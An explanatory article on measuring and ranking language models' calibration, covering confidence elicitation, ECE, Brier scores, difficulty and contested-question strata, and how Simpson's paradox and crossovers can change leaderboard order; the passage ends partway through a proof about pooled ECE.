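# Why calibration rankings of AI models change between easy and contested questions

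## What does it mean to rank AI models by calibration?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is calibrated at the 80% level if it rains on 80% of the days for which it gave an 80% chance of rain. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also answer a question and give a confidence, meaning the probability that the answer is correct. Over many questions, anyone with the answer key can compare a model's confidence with the share of its answers that were right.

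Models are usually overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six question sets and found an average confidence of 88% but an accuracy of 79%. Models differ a lot in calibration, so evaluators have begun to rank them by it as well as by accuracy. Interpreting such a ranking takes a little arithmetic and some attention to how the confidence figures were obtained.

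### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by adding to every question a request for an answer letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 25 means a random guess among four options. This method works on any model, including commercial ones whose inner workings outsiders can't see, but the number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. Some models also refuse certain questions. The study treated each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, because dropping refusals would favor whichever model refuses the most hard questions.

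Models can also state confidence in words. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans allowed both forms, so a model might say "61%" or "medium confidence". Measuring calibration then requires converting the words into numbers. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Tao, Dong and colleagues used a separate language model to look for hedges like "probably" and score the doubt in each answer. Across 80 models, this worked better than asking for a number. Still, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) gives a reason for caution, because models put probability words in much the same order as people do, but the numbers they attach to those words are measurably off.

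A confidence score can also come from the probabilities a language model computes for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Tao and colleagues took the geometric mean of these probabilities over a whole response, so that long responses don't score low just for being long. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. Both methods require token probabilities, which commercial providers often withhold.

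Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and see how often its answers agree. In an example from *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), seven of ten sampled answers agree, so the confidence is 0.7. This takes a lot of computation, and the answers can agree and be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed fifty samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. When at least 80% of the samples from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

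These methods don't all measure confidence in the same thing. Yang and colleagues distinguish confidence in one particular answer from confidence in a question, which estimates the share of all attempts at the question that the model would get right. For AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, the natural measure is a confidence estimate made before the work starts. *Blind Spots* (2026) averages five such estimates per task.

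The method used to get a model's confidence can by itself change a calibration ranking. Yang and colleagues compared two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, on the trivia set TriviaQA. Qwen had the smaller calibration error when the models stated their confidence as a number (0.246 against 0.272), but Olmo had a much smaller error with a version of P(True) (0.170 against 0.325). A calibration ranking is therefore specific to the method used, and a leaderboard that omits the method is hard to interpret.

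### Scoring ten answers

Suppose Model A answers ten questions and gets six right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.0 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 |

**Overconfidence** is mean confidence minus accuracy. Model A's mean confidence is 0.74 and its accuracy is 0.60, so its overconfidence is 0.14. A negative value means underconfidence. But opposite errors cancel in this measure. Model A is underconfident when its confidence is 0.9, where it is always right, and badly overconfident at 0.5, where it is always wrong.

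**Expected calibration error**, or ECE, stops the cancelling. It groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the size of the gap in each bin whatever its sign, and averages the gaps, with fuller bins counting for more:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |cₖ − aₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, and bin k holds nₖ of them, with mean confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ. For Model A this gives 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.22. Evaluators often use ten bins of equal width, but the result varies with the choice of bins and, on small test sets, by chance.

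The **Brier score** does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

B = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Model A scores (0.04 + 1.16 + 0.50) / 10 = 0.17. Lower is better, as with ECE. The score comes from Brier's work at the US Weather Bureau. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) also calculates it for ten cases, using rain forecasts. The original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large as today's. Brier's ten forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on today's scale.

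### A calibrated model that tells you nothing

Model B gives the same ten answers as Model A but assigns each a confidence of 0.6. Six of the ten are correct, so Model B is perfectly calibrated. But a user can't tell from these scores which answers are correct and which are wrong.

Model B lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low confidence is overall. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Model A's answers form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 20 pairs and ties in the other 4, so the AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92. Every pair is a tie for Model B, so its AUROC is 0.5.

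| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Overconfidence | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| ECE | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Model B has the better ECE, and Model A has the better Brier score. Model A is more useful for almost any practical purpose, because a user who accepts only its answers at 0.9 confidence gets four right answers and no wrong ones.

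Real models can show the same lopsidedness. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, its mean confidence was 0.617, but it settled only nine, a rate of 0.103. It was overconfident in every bin, so the ECE of 0.513 nearly equals the gap between its mean confidence and its success rate. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by saying 0.5 each time. Yet its AUROC was 0.714. It settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher, and five of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough estimate because it rests on nine successes, some of them on closely linked problems, but a mathematician choosing which problems to work on could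 plausibly have used the model's ranking while ignoring its stated probabilities.

### What the Brier score adds together

The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination, and there is an exact way to pull them apart. Murphy, a meteorologist, published it in 1973. With ā for overall accuracy and the rest of the notation as in the ECE formula:

B = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

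The first term, *reliability*, is similar to ECE but squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. Despite the name, a low value is good. The term after the minus sign is *resolution*, which grows as accuracy differs more from bin to bin, as it does when confidence separates good answers from bad ones. The last term, *uncertainty*, depends only on how often the answers are right and is highest when half of them are. Model A's score of 0.17 breaks down into 0.07 − 0.14 + 0.24, while Model B's 0.24 is all uncertainty. If confidences vary within a bin, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the score, leaving a small residual.

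Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives the terms in a way that also explains their use. Replacing each of Model A's confidences with the accuracy it achieved at that confidence level (0.9 becomes 1.0, 0.7 becomes 0.5, and 0.5 becomes 0) lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.10. This drop of 0.07 is the reliability term. A constant forecast of 0.6 would score 0.24, which is 0.14 higher than 0.10, and this difference is the resolution term.

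This means that a user can repair poor reliability afterwards by relabelling the numbers, though the weather researchers Zhu and Ebert stress that no such correction improves resolution. Yang and colleagues used labelled training questions to fit a rising curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy, which cut Qwen3-8B's error from 0.467 to 0.027 on SimpleQA, a difficult fact-recall set. Much of that gain probably comes from lowering the model's confidence overall, because it is seldom right on such questions. Ten answers, as in the invented example, would be far too few to fit a curve that stays accurate on new questions.

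Two weather forecasters in the same city predict the same rain, so the uncertainty term in their Brier scores is identical and doesn't affect their ranking. Language models predict whether their own answers are correct, so the term depends on each model's accuracy. It is 0.09 for a model with 90% accuracy and 0.24 for one with 60% accuracy, regardless of the confidence they report. A Brier ranking of AI models is therefore partly an accuracy ranking.

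### Why ECE can reward a worse forecast

Brier's main worry in 1950 was that forecasters would report whatever scored well instead of what they believed. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) use scores where higher is better and call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. The rule is *strictly proper* if no other report does equally well.

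A model minimizes its expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting its true belief. If that belief is q and the model reports p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the squared term depends on the report, and it is zero when p = q. For a belief of 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 if the model reports 0.7 and 0.30 if it reports 1.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can improve when a model's confidence becomes less informative. If Model A stated its average confidence, 0.74, for every answer, its ECE would fall from 0.22 to 0.14, even though it had learned nothing about the questions and no longer showed which answers were shaky. Its Brier score would rise from 0.17 to 0.26. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove that this kind of averaging never raises ECE or any of the other calibration measures in use before theirs. In their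 most extreme example, the true chances of many events are scattered between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets an ECE close to zero, while one who reports each true chance exactly gets at least one third, because every forecast is a different number and is therefore compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. Grouping forecasts into wide bins reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

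Developers choose a model's training methods and prompts, and optimising these for ECE may produce confidence scores that vary less between questions. Hartline and colleagues offer a replacement for ECE that uses two bins with a randomly placed boundary, and *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) corrects the error measure for questions with several possible answers. The Brier score can't replace a pure calibration measure because a perfectly calibrated model can still score well above zero, as Model B does.

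### What a leaderboard does with these numbers

A calibration leaderboard runs every model on the same questions, computes one or more of these scores and sorts. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used 200 private questions, ran each model three times and sorted by Brier score. Three of their fifteen models each lead one column:

| Model | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 0.069 | 76.0% |
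| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 0.086 | 82.7% |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 0.067 | 76.6% |

Some of these leads are very small. Claude beats Gemini on the Brier score only before rounding, and GPT-5's lead over Claude in ECE is much smaller than the variation between runs. But Gemini has a clear lead in accuracy, and it doesn't lead in ECE.

People use such a ranking for different purposes. An engineer who routes queries might have a cheap model answer the questions it is confident about and send the rest to a stronger one. A company might send every answer with confidence below 0.8 to a human reviewer and expect at least 80% of the others to be right. It can rely on that only if the model is calibrated; with gpt-4.1's agreement scores on GPQA, nearly half of the answers that skipped review would have been wrong. A team that can check only fifty answers a day needs just the order of the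 confidences, so discrimination matters to them and calibration hardly does. A buyer choosing between models may look only at which one ranks first.

All of them will use the model on their own questions, which are not the leaderboard's. Every formula above is an average over a set of questions, so calibration belongs to a model and a question set together. Gneiting and Raftery warn that in weather forecasting, a score can be better for one location or season and worse for another. Michael and colleagues found language models most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones, and *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reports pairs of models that swap places once the comparison adjusts for accuracy. A model can even lead on every kind of question and trail in the overall score, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. So one model may be the best calibrated where the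 answer is clear, and another where questions are hard or informed people disagree, while the leaderboard shows a single order that depends on how many questions of each kind its makers included.

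## How are questions sorted into easy, hard and contested?

To find out whether a leaderboard's order depends on its questions, an evaluator has to sort them into strata, which are subsets that share a property such as being easy. Two properties matter here, and people often run them together. Difficulty is how much knowledge or effort a good answer takes. A question is contested if informed people give different answers to it. Either can occur without the other:

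| | Settled answer | Contested answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | What is 7 × 8? | Does pineapple belong on pizza? |
| **Hard** | Is this 40-page proof valid? | Should a country build nuclear plants to cut emissions? |

A question's difficulty is separate from whether it is contested. An expert may need weeks to check a proof, but the proof is either valid or not. Almost anyone can say in a second which pizza is best, but no amount of expertise will make people agree. Evaluators usually estimate difficulty from how often people or models get a question wrong, which requires an answer key. On a contested question, that failure rate partly measures disagreement with whoever wrote the key.

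### Measuring difficulty

The most direct measure of difficulty is the share of people who get a question right. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students. They gave the same questions to 21 language models and ranked the questions' difficulty by the models' errors. The rank correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Of the questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were solved by over 90% of the models. The correlation is low partly because the models did so well that their errors gave little basis for ranking the questions. On three sets of English and maths questions, the correlation was between 0.30 and 0.39.

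Other comparisons give similar figures. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared results from 10,000 players of each New York Times Spelling Bee puzzle with the models' misses and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) found a correlation of 0.38 for predictions about physics videos. A study that calls a question easy therefore needs to say for whom. Human difficulty is better for studying whether people can guess when to trust a model, and model difficulty is better for explaining the model's own errors.

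Response time needs no answer key, so it also works for contested questions. But people take longer over long questions than short ones, and someone who gives up at once on a hopeless question looks the same as someone who finds it trivial.

Another weakness of comparing separate questions is that they differ in topic as well as difficulty. Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, avoided this by making each question easier as it goes along. Expert trivia writers wrote 243 questions, each a series of clues to one answer, with the hardest first. One question opens with a clue about an artist who used a relative's genetic material to clone part of a man's body, and ends by asking for a Dutch painter's portraits of himself with a bandaged ear. In live matches, 17 human teams and three models competed to interrupt with the right answer.

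Accuracy rose with each clue for both people and models, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o stayed below 50% until they had at least 90% of the clues. The models, especially GPT-4, were most overconfident when they had few clues. The question writers could see guesses from an older model, GPT-3.5, as they wrote, and they aimed to keep it from answering correctly until the second-last sentence. This partly explains why the models' accuracy rose so late.

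Sung and colleagues also devised a score that counts confidence as a gain when the answer is right and a loss when it is wrong. The score gives more weight to clues at which few human teams had answered correctly. This weighting changed one ranking, in which confidence came from token probabilities. Llama-3.1-70B had a slightly lower error than GPT-4o before weighting (0.651 against 0.654) and a higher one after it (0.679 against 0.661). The score isn't a proper scoring rule, because a model that estimates its chance of being right at 60% gets its best expected score by reporting 100%.

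Sometimes an evaluator can calculate difficulty without testing anyone. If an urn holds 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, the best possible guess about the color of the next draw is right 70% of the time. The benchmark LifeEval uses this kind of calculated upper limit on accuracy.

The cheapest measure is the share of models that answer correctly. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, refines this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that model j gets question i right is:

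P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − bᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when the two are equal, 88% when ability is two points higher, and 12% when it is two points lower.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, applied this theory to 25 benchmarks, most of them with 12 models of very different sizes. They argue that a raw failure rate isn't enough, because a question that strong models fail is harder than one that the same number of weak models fail. But if every model answers every question, the Rasch model's difficulty estimate, b, ranks the questions in the same order as the failure rate. More flexible versions of the Rasch model can give a different order, because they also estimate how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones.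 The gain may be small in practice, since *RIDE* (2025) reports that, on maths problems, the failure rate and difficulty from item response theory have similar correlations with human difficulty ratings.

Difficulty estimates also depend on which models are used to make them. In *RankLLM* (2026), estimates from a pool of models of mixed sizes matched the consensus of 20 human judges 90% of the time, compared with 39% to 64% for pools of similar-sized models.

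### Measuring contestedness

Researchers usually measure how contested a question is by how much annotators' votes split. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) recruited 480 people to say which digits each image could show, and collected about six responses per image. The annotators were unanimous on 60% of ordinary handwritten digits, but on only 19% of images that a neural network made by blending two digits.

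Annotators can split on a question because it is hard rather than contested. If someone writes a smudged 4, the right answer is 4 even if half the annotators see a 9. Pavlovic and colleagues list several reasons why people differ, including different readings of the instructions, gaps in background knowledge, and items that belong to two categories. A small neural network trained on the original labels got 94% of the unanimous handwritten digits right and 72% of the others, so the split votes here seem to reflect difficulty. Six votes are also so few that if one person in ten would dissent, a panel will still be unanimous 53% of the time.

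A survey of experts fits the definition of a contested question more closely because it counts only informed people. Whoever runs it still has to separate disputes over facts from disputes over values. Two doctors may agree that an operation adds a year of life on average and leaves one patient in ten in chronic pain, yet disagree about whether to recommend it. More evidence could change their estimates but might never settle the recommendation. Asking about the facts and the recommendation separately shows which one they disagree about.

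Contested questions also differ from unknowable ones. Nobody knows what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, but historians don't argue about it, because they agree that there is no evidence. Before a fair coin is tossed, informed people agree that the right confidence in heads is 50%, and that confidence can be scored once the coin lands. On a contested question, each side has reasons for its answer, and the answer key records which side the test's author took. If annotators must choose an answer to an unknowable question, their guesses will scatter and their votes will look like a dispute. An "unsure" option, which Pavlovic and colleagues included, helps to tell the two kinds of question apart.

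### The circularity problem

Sorting questions by the ranked models' own errors, which the evaluator already has, can make calibration appear to vary with difficulty even when it doesn't. Suppose three models each have a 75% chance of getting any question right, independently of one another, and always state 75% confidence. All three are perfectly calibrated, and no question is harder than any other. If the evaluator labels a question "hard" when at least two of the three models get it wrong, about 16% of the questions qualify by chance, and each model is right on only 30% of those. Every model then looks overconfident by 45 percentage points on the hard questions and underconfident by 8 points on the rest.

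*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) defines *circular analysis* as using the same data to define groups and then to draw conclusions about them. Psychologists had already found a version of this problem in studies of human confidence. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) gives an example with four groups of answers, each with 75% confidence and 75% true accuracy. Measurement error moves the observed accuracy to 80% in two groups and 70% in the other two. The first two then look underconfident and the other two overconfident, although no real bias exists.

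One remedy is to sort the questions separately for each model, using only the other models' answers. In the example with three models, each model is still right 75% of the time on questions that both of the others got wrong, so the false pattern disappears. Lin, Sun and colleagues did this in *FinExam-10K* (2026), with 10,198 finance exam questions and a panel of 17 models. They call a question Hard if at most a third of the panel gets it right and Easy if at least two thirds does, after giving commercial and locally run models equal weight. When they report a model's results by difficulty, they recompute these bands without that model. The best model scored 85% overall, but the best score on Hard questions was 35%. Low scores on Hard questions are largely a result of how the band is defined, because it contains only questions that most of the panel got wrong.

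One drawback of leaving a model out is that each model gets a slightly different set of hard questions, which makes models harder to compare. Another is that real models make many of the same mistakes. On the physics videos in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, the overlap in errors averaged 0.41 between two models and 0.26 between models and people, on a scale from 0 to 1. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out that one model's errors reflect both the difficulty of a question and that model's own weaknesses. The same is true of the errors of a panel of models that share weaknesses.

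It is safer to sort questions into groups before any model answers them. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) bases the difficulty of its species image questions only on the biological classification and the answer key, and uses the same groups for every model. Fixing the groups in advance also prevents an evaluator from moving the line between easy and hard until a favoured model comes out ahead.

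Labels set in advance can be wrong. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators labelled 406 questions on Indian financial regulation as easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of twelve models. The researchers reported the mismatch and rightly kept the labels, since relabelling to fit the results would have made the analysis circular. Evaluators could measure difficulty without that circularity by using past human success rates or the errors of a panel of models that aren't in the ranking.

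### Strata based on disagreement among models

Evaluators without human votes might use disagreement among models instead. The most detailed evidence on models' confidence on such questions comes from *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026). They asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question in six sets, then compared these replies with the models' actual performance. Their "contentious" subset contains the questions that between 10% and 90% of the models get right and between 10% and 90% say they can answer.

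Moran and Whiting gave each question one score for performance and one for confidence. These are roughly the numbers of models that were right and that said yes, with more weight on models that follow the shared pattern. The correlation between the two scores fell on every set once only contentious questions remained:

| Question set | All questions | Contentious questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 0.59 | 0.23 |
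| Omni-MATH (olympiad maths) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench (contracts) | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Some of this drop is expected, because cutting off the extremes of both scales tends to weaken a correlation. But the correlation barely fell, from 0.36 to 0.34, when Moran and Whiting instead asked models that had solved a MATH problem with the help of a worked solution whether they could have solved it without that help. Still, on most sets the models' collective confidence mainly reflected the questions on which nearly all of them agreed.

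Moran and Whiting suggest that on contentious questions, confidence depends on surface cues such as length, vocabulary and apparent complexity. This is plausible, but the drop alone doesn't show it. A direct test would be to reword questions so that they look harder or easier without changing how hard they are.

The models seem to share these cues, whatever they are. On SQuAD, differences in confidence between models barely tracked differences in their performance. The rank correlation averaged 0.04, and it vanished among models of similar accuracy. MATH looked like an exception, but Moran and Whiting noticed that some models were working out the problem before saying whether they could solve it. They conclude that on factual questions, models judge much the same questions to be hard and differ mainly in how readily they say they can answer. However, yes-or-no answers may hide finer differences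 that a scale from 0 to 100 would reveal.

Disagreement among models is a poor basis for strata in a calibration ranking. The contentious subset depends on both correctness and confidence, the two things that calibration compares, so the grouping is circular. It leaves out questions that every model gets confidently wrong, which are the worst cases of miscalibration. It also leaves out a policy question that divides experts if every model gives the answer in the key, but includes a plain trivia question if half the models know the answer. Membership also changes whenever someone adds a model to the panel. The subset can help to find questions on which models differ, but finding out whether a question is contested requires asking informed people.

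## When can an overall score contradict the scores in every stratum?

Once an evaluator has sorted questions into strata, every model has a score in each stratum and a pooled score over all the questions. The two can point in opposite directions. The best-known example comes from medicine. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared treatments for kidney stones. They counted a treatment as a success if, after three months, the stones had gone or were smaller than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and a type of keyhole surgery in 83%. But the counts by stone size, which *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) reprints, favour open surgery for small stones and for large ones:

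| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81/87 (93%) | 234/270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192/263 (73%) | 55/80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273/350 (78%) | 289/350 (83%) |

Large stones are harder to treat, and doctors usually chose open surgery for them. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of the keyhole patients. Each overall rate is an average of the rates for small and large stones, but the two averages use different weights:

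Open surgery: 0.25 × 93% + 0.75 × 73% = 78%

Keyhole surgery: 0.77 × 87% + 0.23 × 69% = 83%

The overall success rate for keyhole surgery therefore comes mostly from easy cases, and the rate for open surgery comes mostly from hard ones. If both treatments had been used on the same mix of stones as in all 700 patients, with the success rates in each stratum unchanged, open surgery would have succeeded 83% of the time and keyhole surgery 78%.

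This effect is called Simpson's paradox, after the statistician Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the disease killed a larger share of known patients in Italy than in China, even though the share was larger in China within every age group.

The paradox requires both an unequal mix of patients and a gap between strata large enough that the worse treatment does better on easy cases than the better treatment does on hard ones. Here, keyhole surgery succeeded on 87% of small stones, while open surgery succeeded on 73% of large ones. A treatment's overall rate is an average of its rates in the strata, so it can't fall outside their range. If open surgery's worst rate had been higher than keyhole surgery's best, open surgery would have led overall with any mix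 of patients.

### Crossovers and reversals

A Simpson reversal between two AI models would mean that one scores better than the other on both easy and contested questions, yet worse overall. It is easy to confuse with a crossover, in which one model is better on easy questions and the other is better on contested ones.

Crossovers are common. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared models' accuracy by subject and found that 29.5% of model pairs swapped ranks between science questions and questions on art and sports. Reversals seem to be much rarer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which they appeared in fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables. That figure is a poor guide to how often they appear when someone deliberately gives the hard cases to one side, as the kidney doctors did.

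In a crossover, the better model for a user depends on what share of their questions are contested. In a reversal like the kidney-stone example, one model is better on every kind of question, so the user should choose it whatever the mix and ignore the pooled score.

Researchers sometimes use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies it to a study of whether reducing one bias in a language model makes other biases worse. The study found no such side effect overall, but significant harm in ambiguous contexts. An average can hide a problem like this without any reversal, because the affected cases are only part of the data.

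### Why the Brier score can't reverse on a shared test

Suppose that every model answers the same questions, and a share *w* of them are contested. The Brier score is a mean over questions, so each model's overall score is a weighted mean of its two stratum scores:

Overall score = (1 − w) · (easy score) + w · (contested score)

Because the questions are the same, *w* is the same for every model. Subtracting one model's equation from another's gives:

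Overall difference = (1 − w) · (easy difference) + w · (contested difference)

The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. If one model has the lower score in both strata, both differences have the same sign, and so does their weighted sum. That model also has the lower overall score, whatever the value of *w*. The same holds for any number of strata, and for any other score that is a plain average over questions, such as accuracy.

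*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives a related result called the sure-thing theorem. An action that makes an event more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely overall, provided that the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. That condition failed when doctors chose a treatment by stone size, but it holds when one model replaces another on a fixed test, because the questions stay the same.

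The proof also requires every model to have the same strata. *FinExam-10K*, the finance benchmark, avoids circularity by sorting questions separately for each model, but this gives each model its own value of *w* and its own set of hard questions. A reversal is then possible even though all the models answered the same questions.

### How many contested questions change the order?

A crossover can change the overall order on a shared test, and the point at which it does so is easy to calculate. Let Model A lead by *e* on easy questions and Model B lead by *c* on contested ones, with both leads positive. Model A's overall lead is then:

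(1 − w) · e − w · c = e − w · (e + c)

This is positive when *w* is below e/(e + c) and negative when *w* is above it. The two models tie when the share of contested questions is exactly:

w* = e / (e + c)

For example, suppose two invented models have these Brier scores:

| | Easy | Contested | Overall, 20% contested | Overall, 40% contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.104 | 0.148 |
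| Model B | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.116 | 0.142 |

Here *e* is 0.03 and *c* is 0.06, so the order changes when one third of the questions are contested. On a test of 200 questions, swapping 40 easy questions for contested ones would move the result from the 20% column to the 40% column and put Model B first, even though neither model had changed.

The tipping point depends only on the ratio of the two leads. If Model B's lead on contested questions is nine times Model A's lead on easy ones, the overall order changes when contested questions make up 10% of the total. A model that is slightly better on most questions can therefore rank lower overall if it does much worse on the small share that remains.

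Model A's overall lead equals (e + c) · (w* − w), so it shrinks as the mix approaches the tipping point. Two models with nearly equal pooled scores may be nearly equal on every kind of question, or they may be very different but tested on a mix near their tipping point. A user with an unusual mix of questions can choose either model in the first case, but in the second, the wrong choice could be much worse calibrated on that mix. A leaderboard that gives only pooled scores doesn't show which case applies.

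### When models answer different questions

If models answer different questions, they no longer share the same weights, and even the Brier score can reverse. In this example, Model A answers mostly easy questions and Model B mostly hard ones:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.08 (90 questions) | 0.30 (10 questions) | 0.102 |
| Model B | 0.05 (10 questions) | 0.25 (90 questions) | 0.230 |

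Model B has the better score in both strata, but its pooled score is more than twice as bad. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, Model B would score 0.15 and Model A 0.19.

Brier scores are especially prone to this because their uncertainty term varies so much with difficulty: it is 0.09 at 90% accuracy and 0.24 at 60%. The three *Confidence Bench* models discussed earlier were within 0.014 of one another, so a modest difference in the questions could easily outweigh a real difference between such models.

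A company could produce a reversal by accident if it sends easy queries to a cheap model and difficult ones to a stronger model, then compares their calibration using its logs. It has selected cases as the kidney doctors did, so the stronger model may look worse. An evaluator who drops refused questions can cause the same problem. Comparing scores that two developers published for different test sets is even riskier, because the strata may not match.

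*Simpson's Paradox and the implications for medical trials* (Fenton, Neil and Constantinou, 2015) gives an example from a school. Fred averages 50 on seven modules in his first year and 70 on three in his second. Jane averages 40 on two modules in her first year and 62 on eight in her second. Fred has the higher average in each year, but Jane has the higher average over all ten modules, 57.6 against 56.0, because she took most of hers in the year when both students got better marks.

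Averaging each student's two yearly averages gives 60 for Fred and 51 for Jane. Both years count equally for both students, so this method can't produce a reversal. An evaluator can average scores across strata in the same way, with any weights that are the same for every model, but the result will still be misleading if one model faced harder questions within a stratum.

### When the metric isn't an average

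Model rankings by expected calibration error (ECE) can reverse even when all models answer the same questions. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is contested, and an answer key determines which answers count as right. Model A's stated confidence is always 80%, while Model B's is 90% on easy questions and 80% on contested ones.

| | Confidence, easy | Accuracy, easy | Confidence, contested | Accuracy, contested | ECE in each half | Pooled ECE |
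|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Model B | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Model B is better calibrated on both halves of the test, but Model A has the better pooled ECE. All of Model A's answers fall into one confidence bin, where its underconfidence on easy questions cancels its overconfidence on contested ones. Over the whole test, Model A is right 80% of the time at 80% confidence, so its pooled ECE is zero. Model B is overconfident on both halves, so its errors don't cancel.

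ECE ignores the direction of each bin's error, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes, but only after averaging within the bin, when errors of opposite sign have already cancelled. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023), which studied image-recognition models, calls this the cancellation effect.

Pooling can hide calibration error in this way but can't create it. To prove this, let nₖₛ be the number of answers in bin k that come from stratum s, and let gₖₛ be their mean confidence minus their accuracy. With N answers in total, pooling adds the gaps within each bin before removing the sign:

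Pooled ECE = (1/N) · Σₖ |Σₛ nₖₛ gₖₛ|

Calculating ECE separately in each stratum, then averaging with weights equal to the strata's shares of the test, removes the sign before adding:

Mean of the stratum ECEs = (1/N) · Σₖ Σₛ nₖₛ |gₖₛ|

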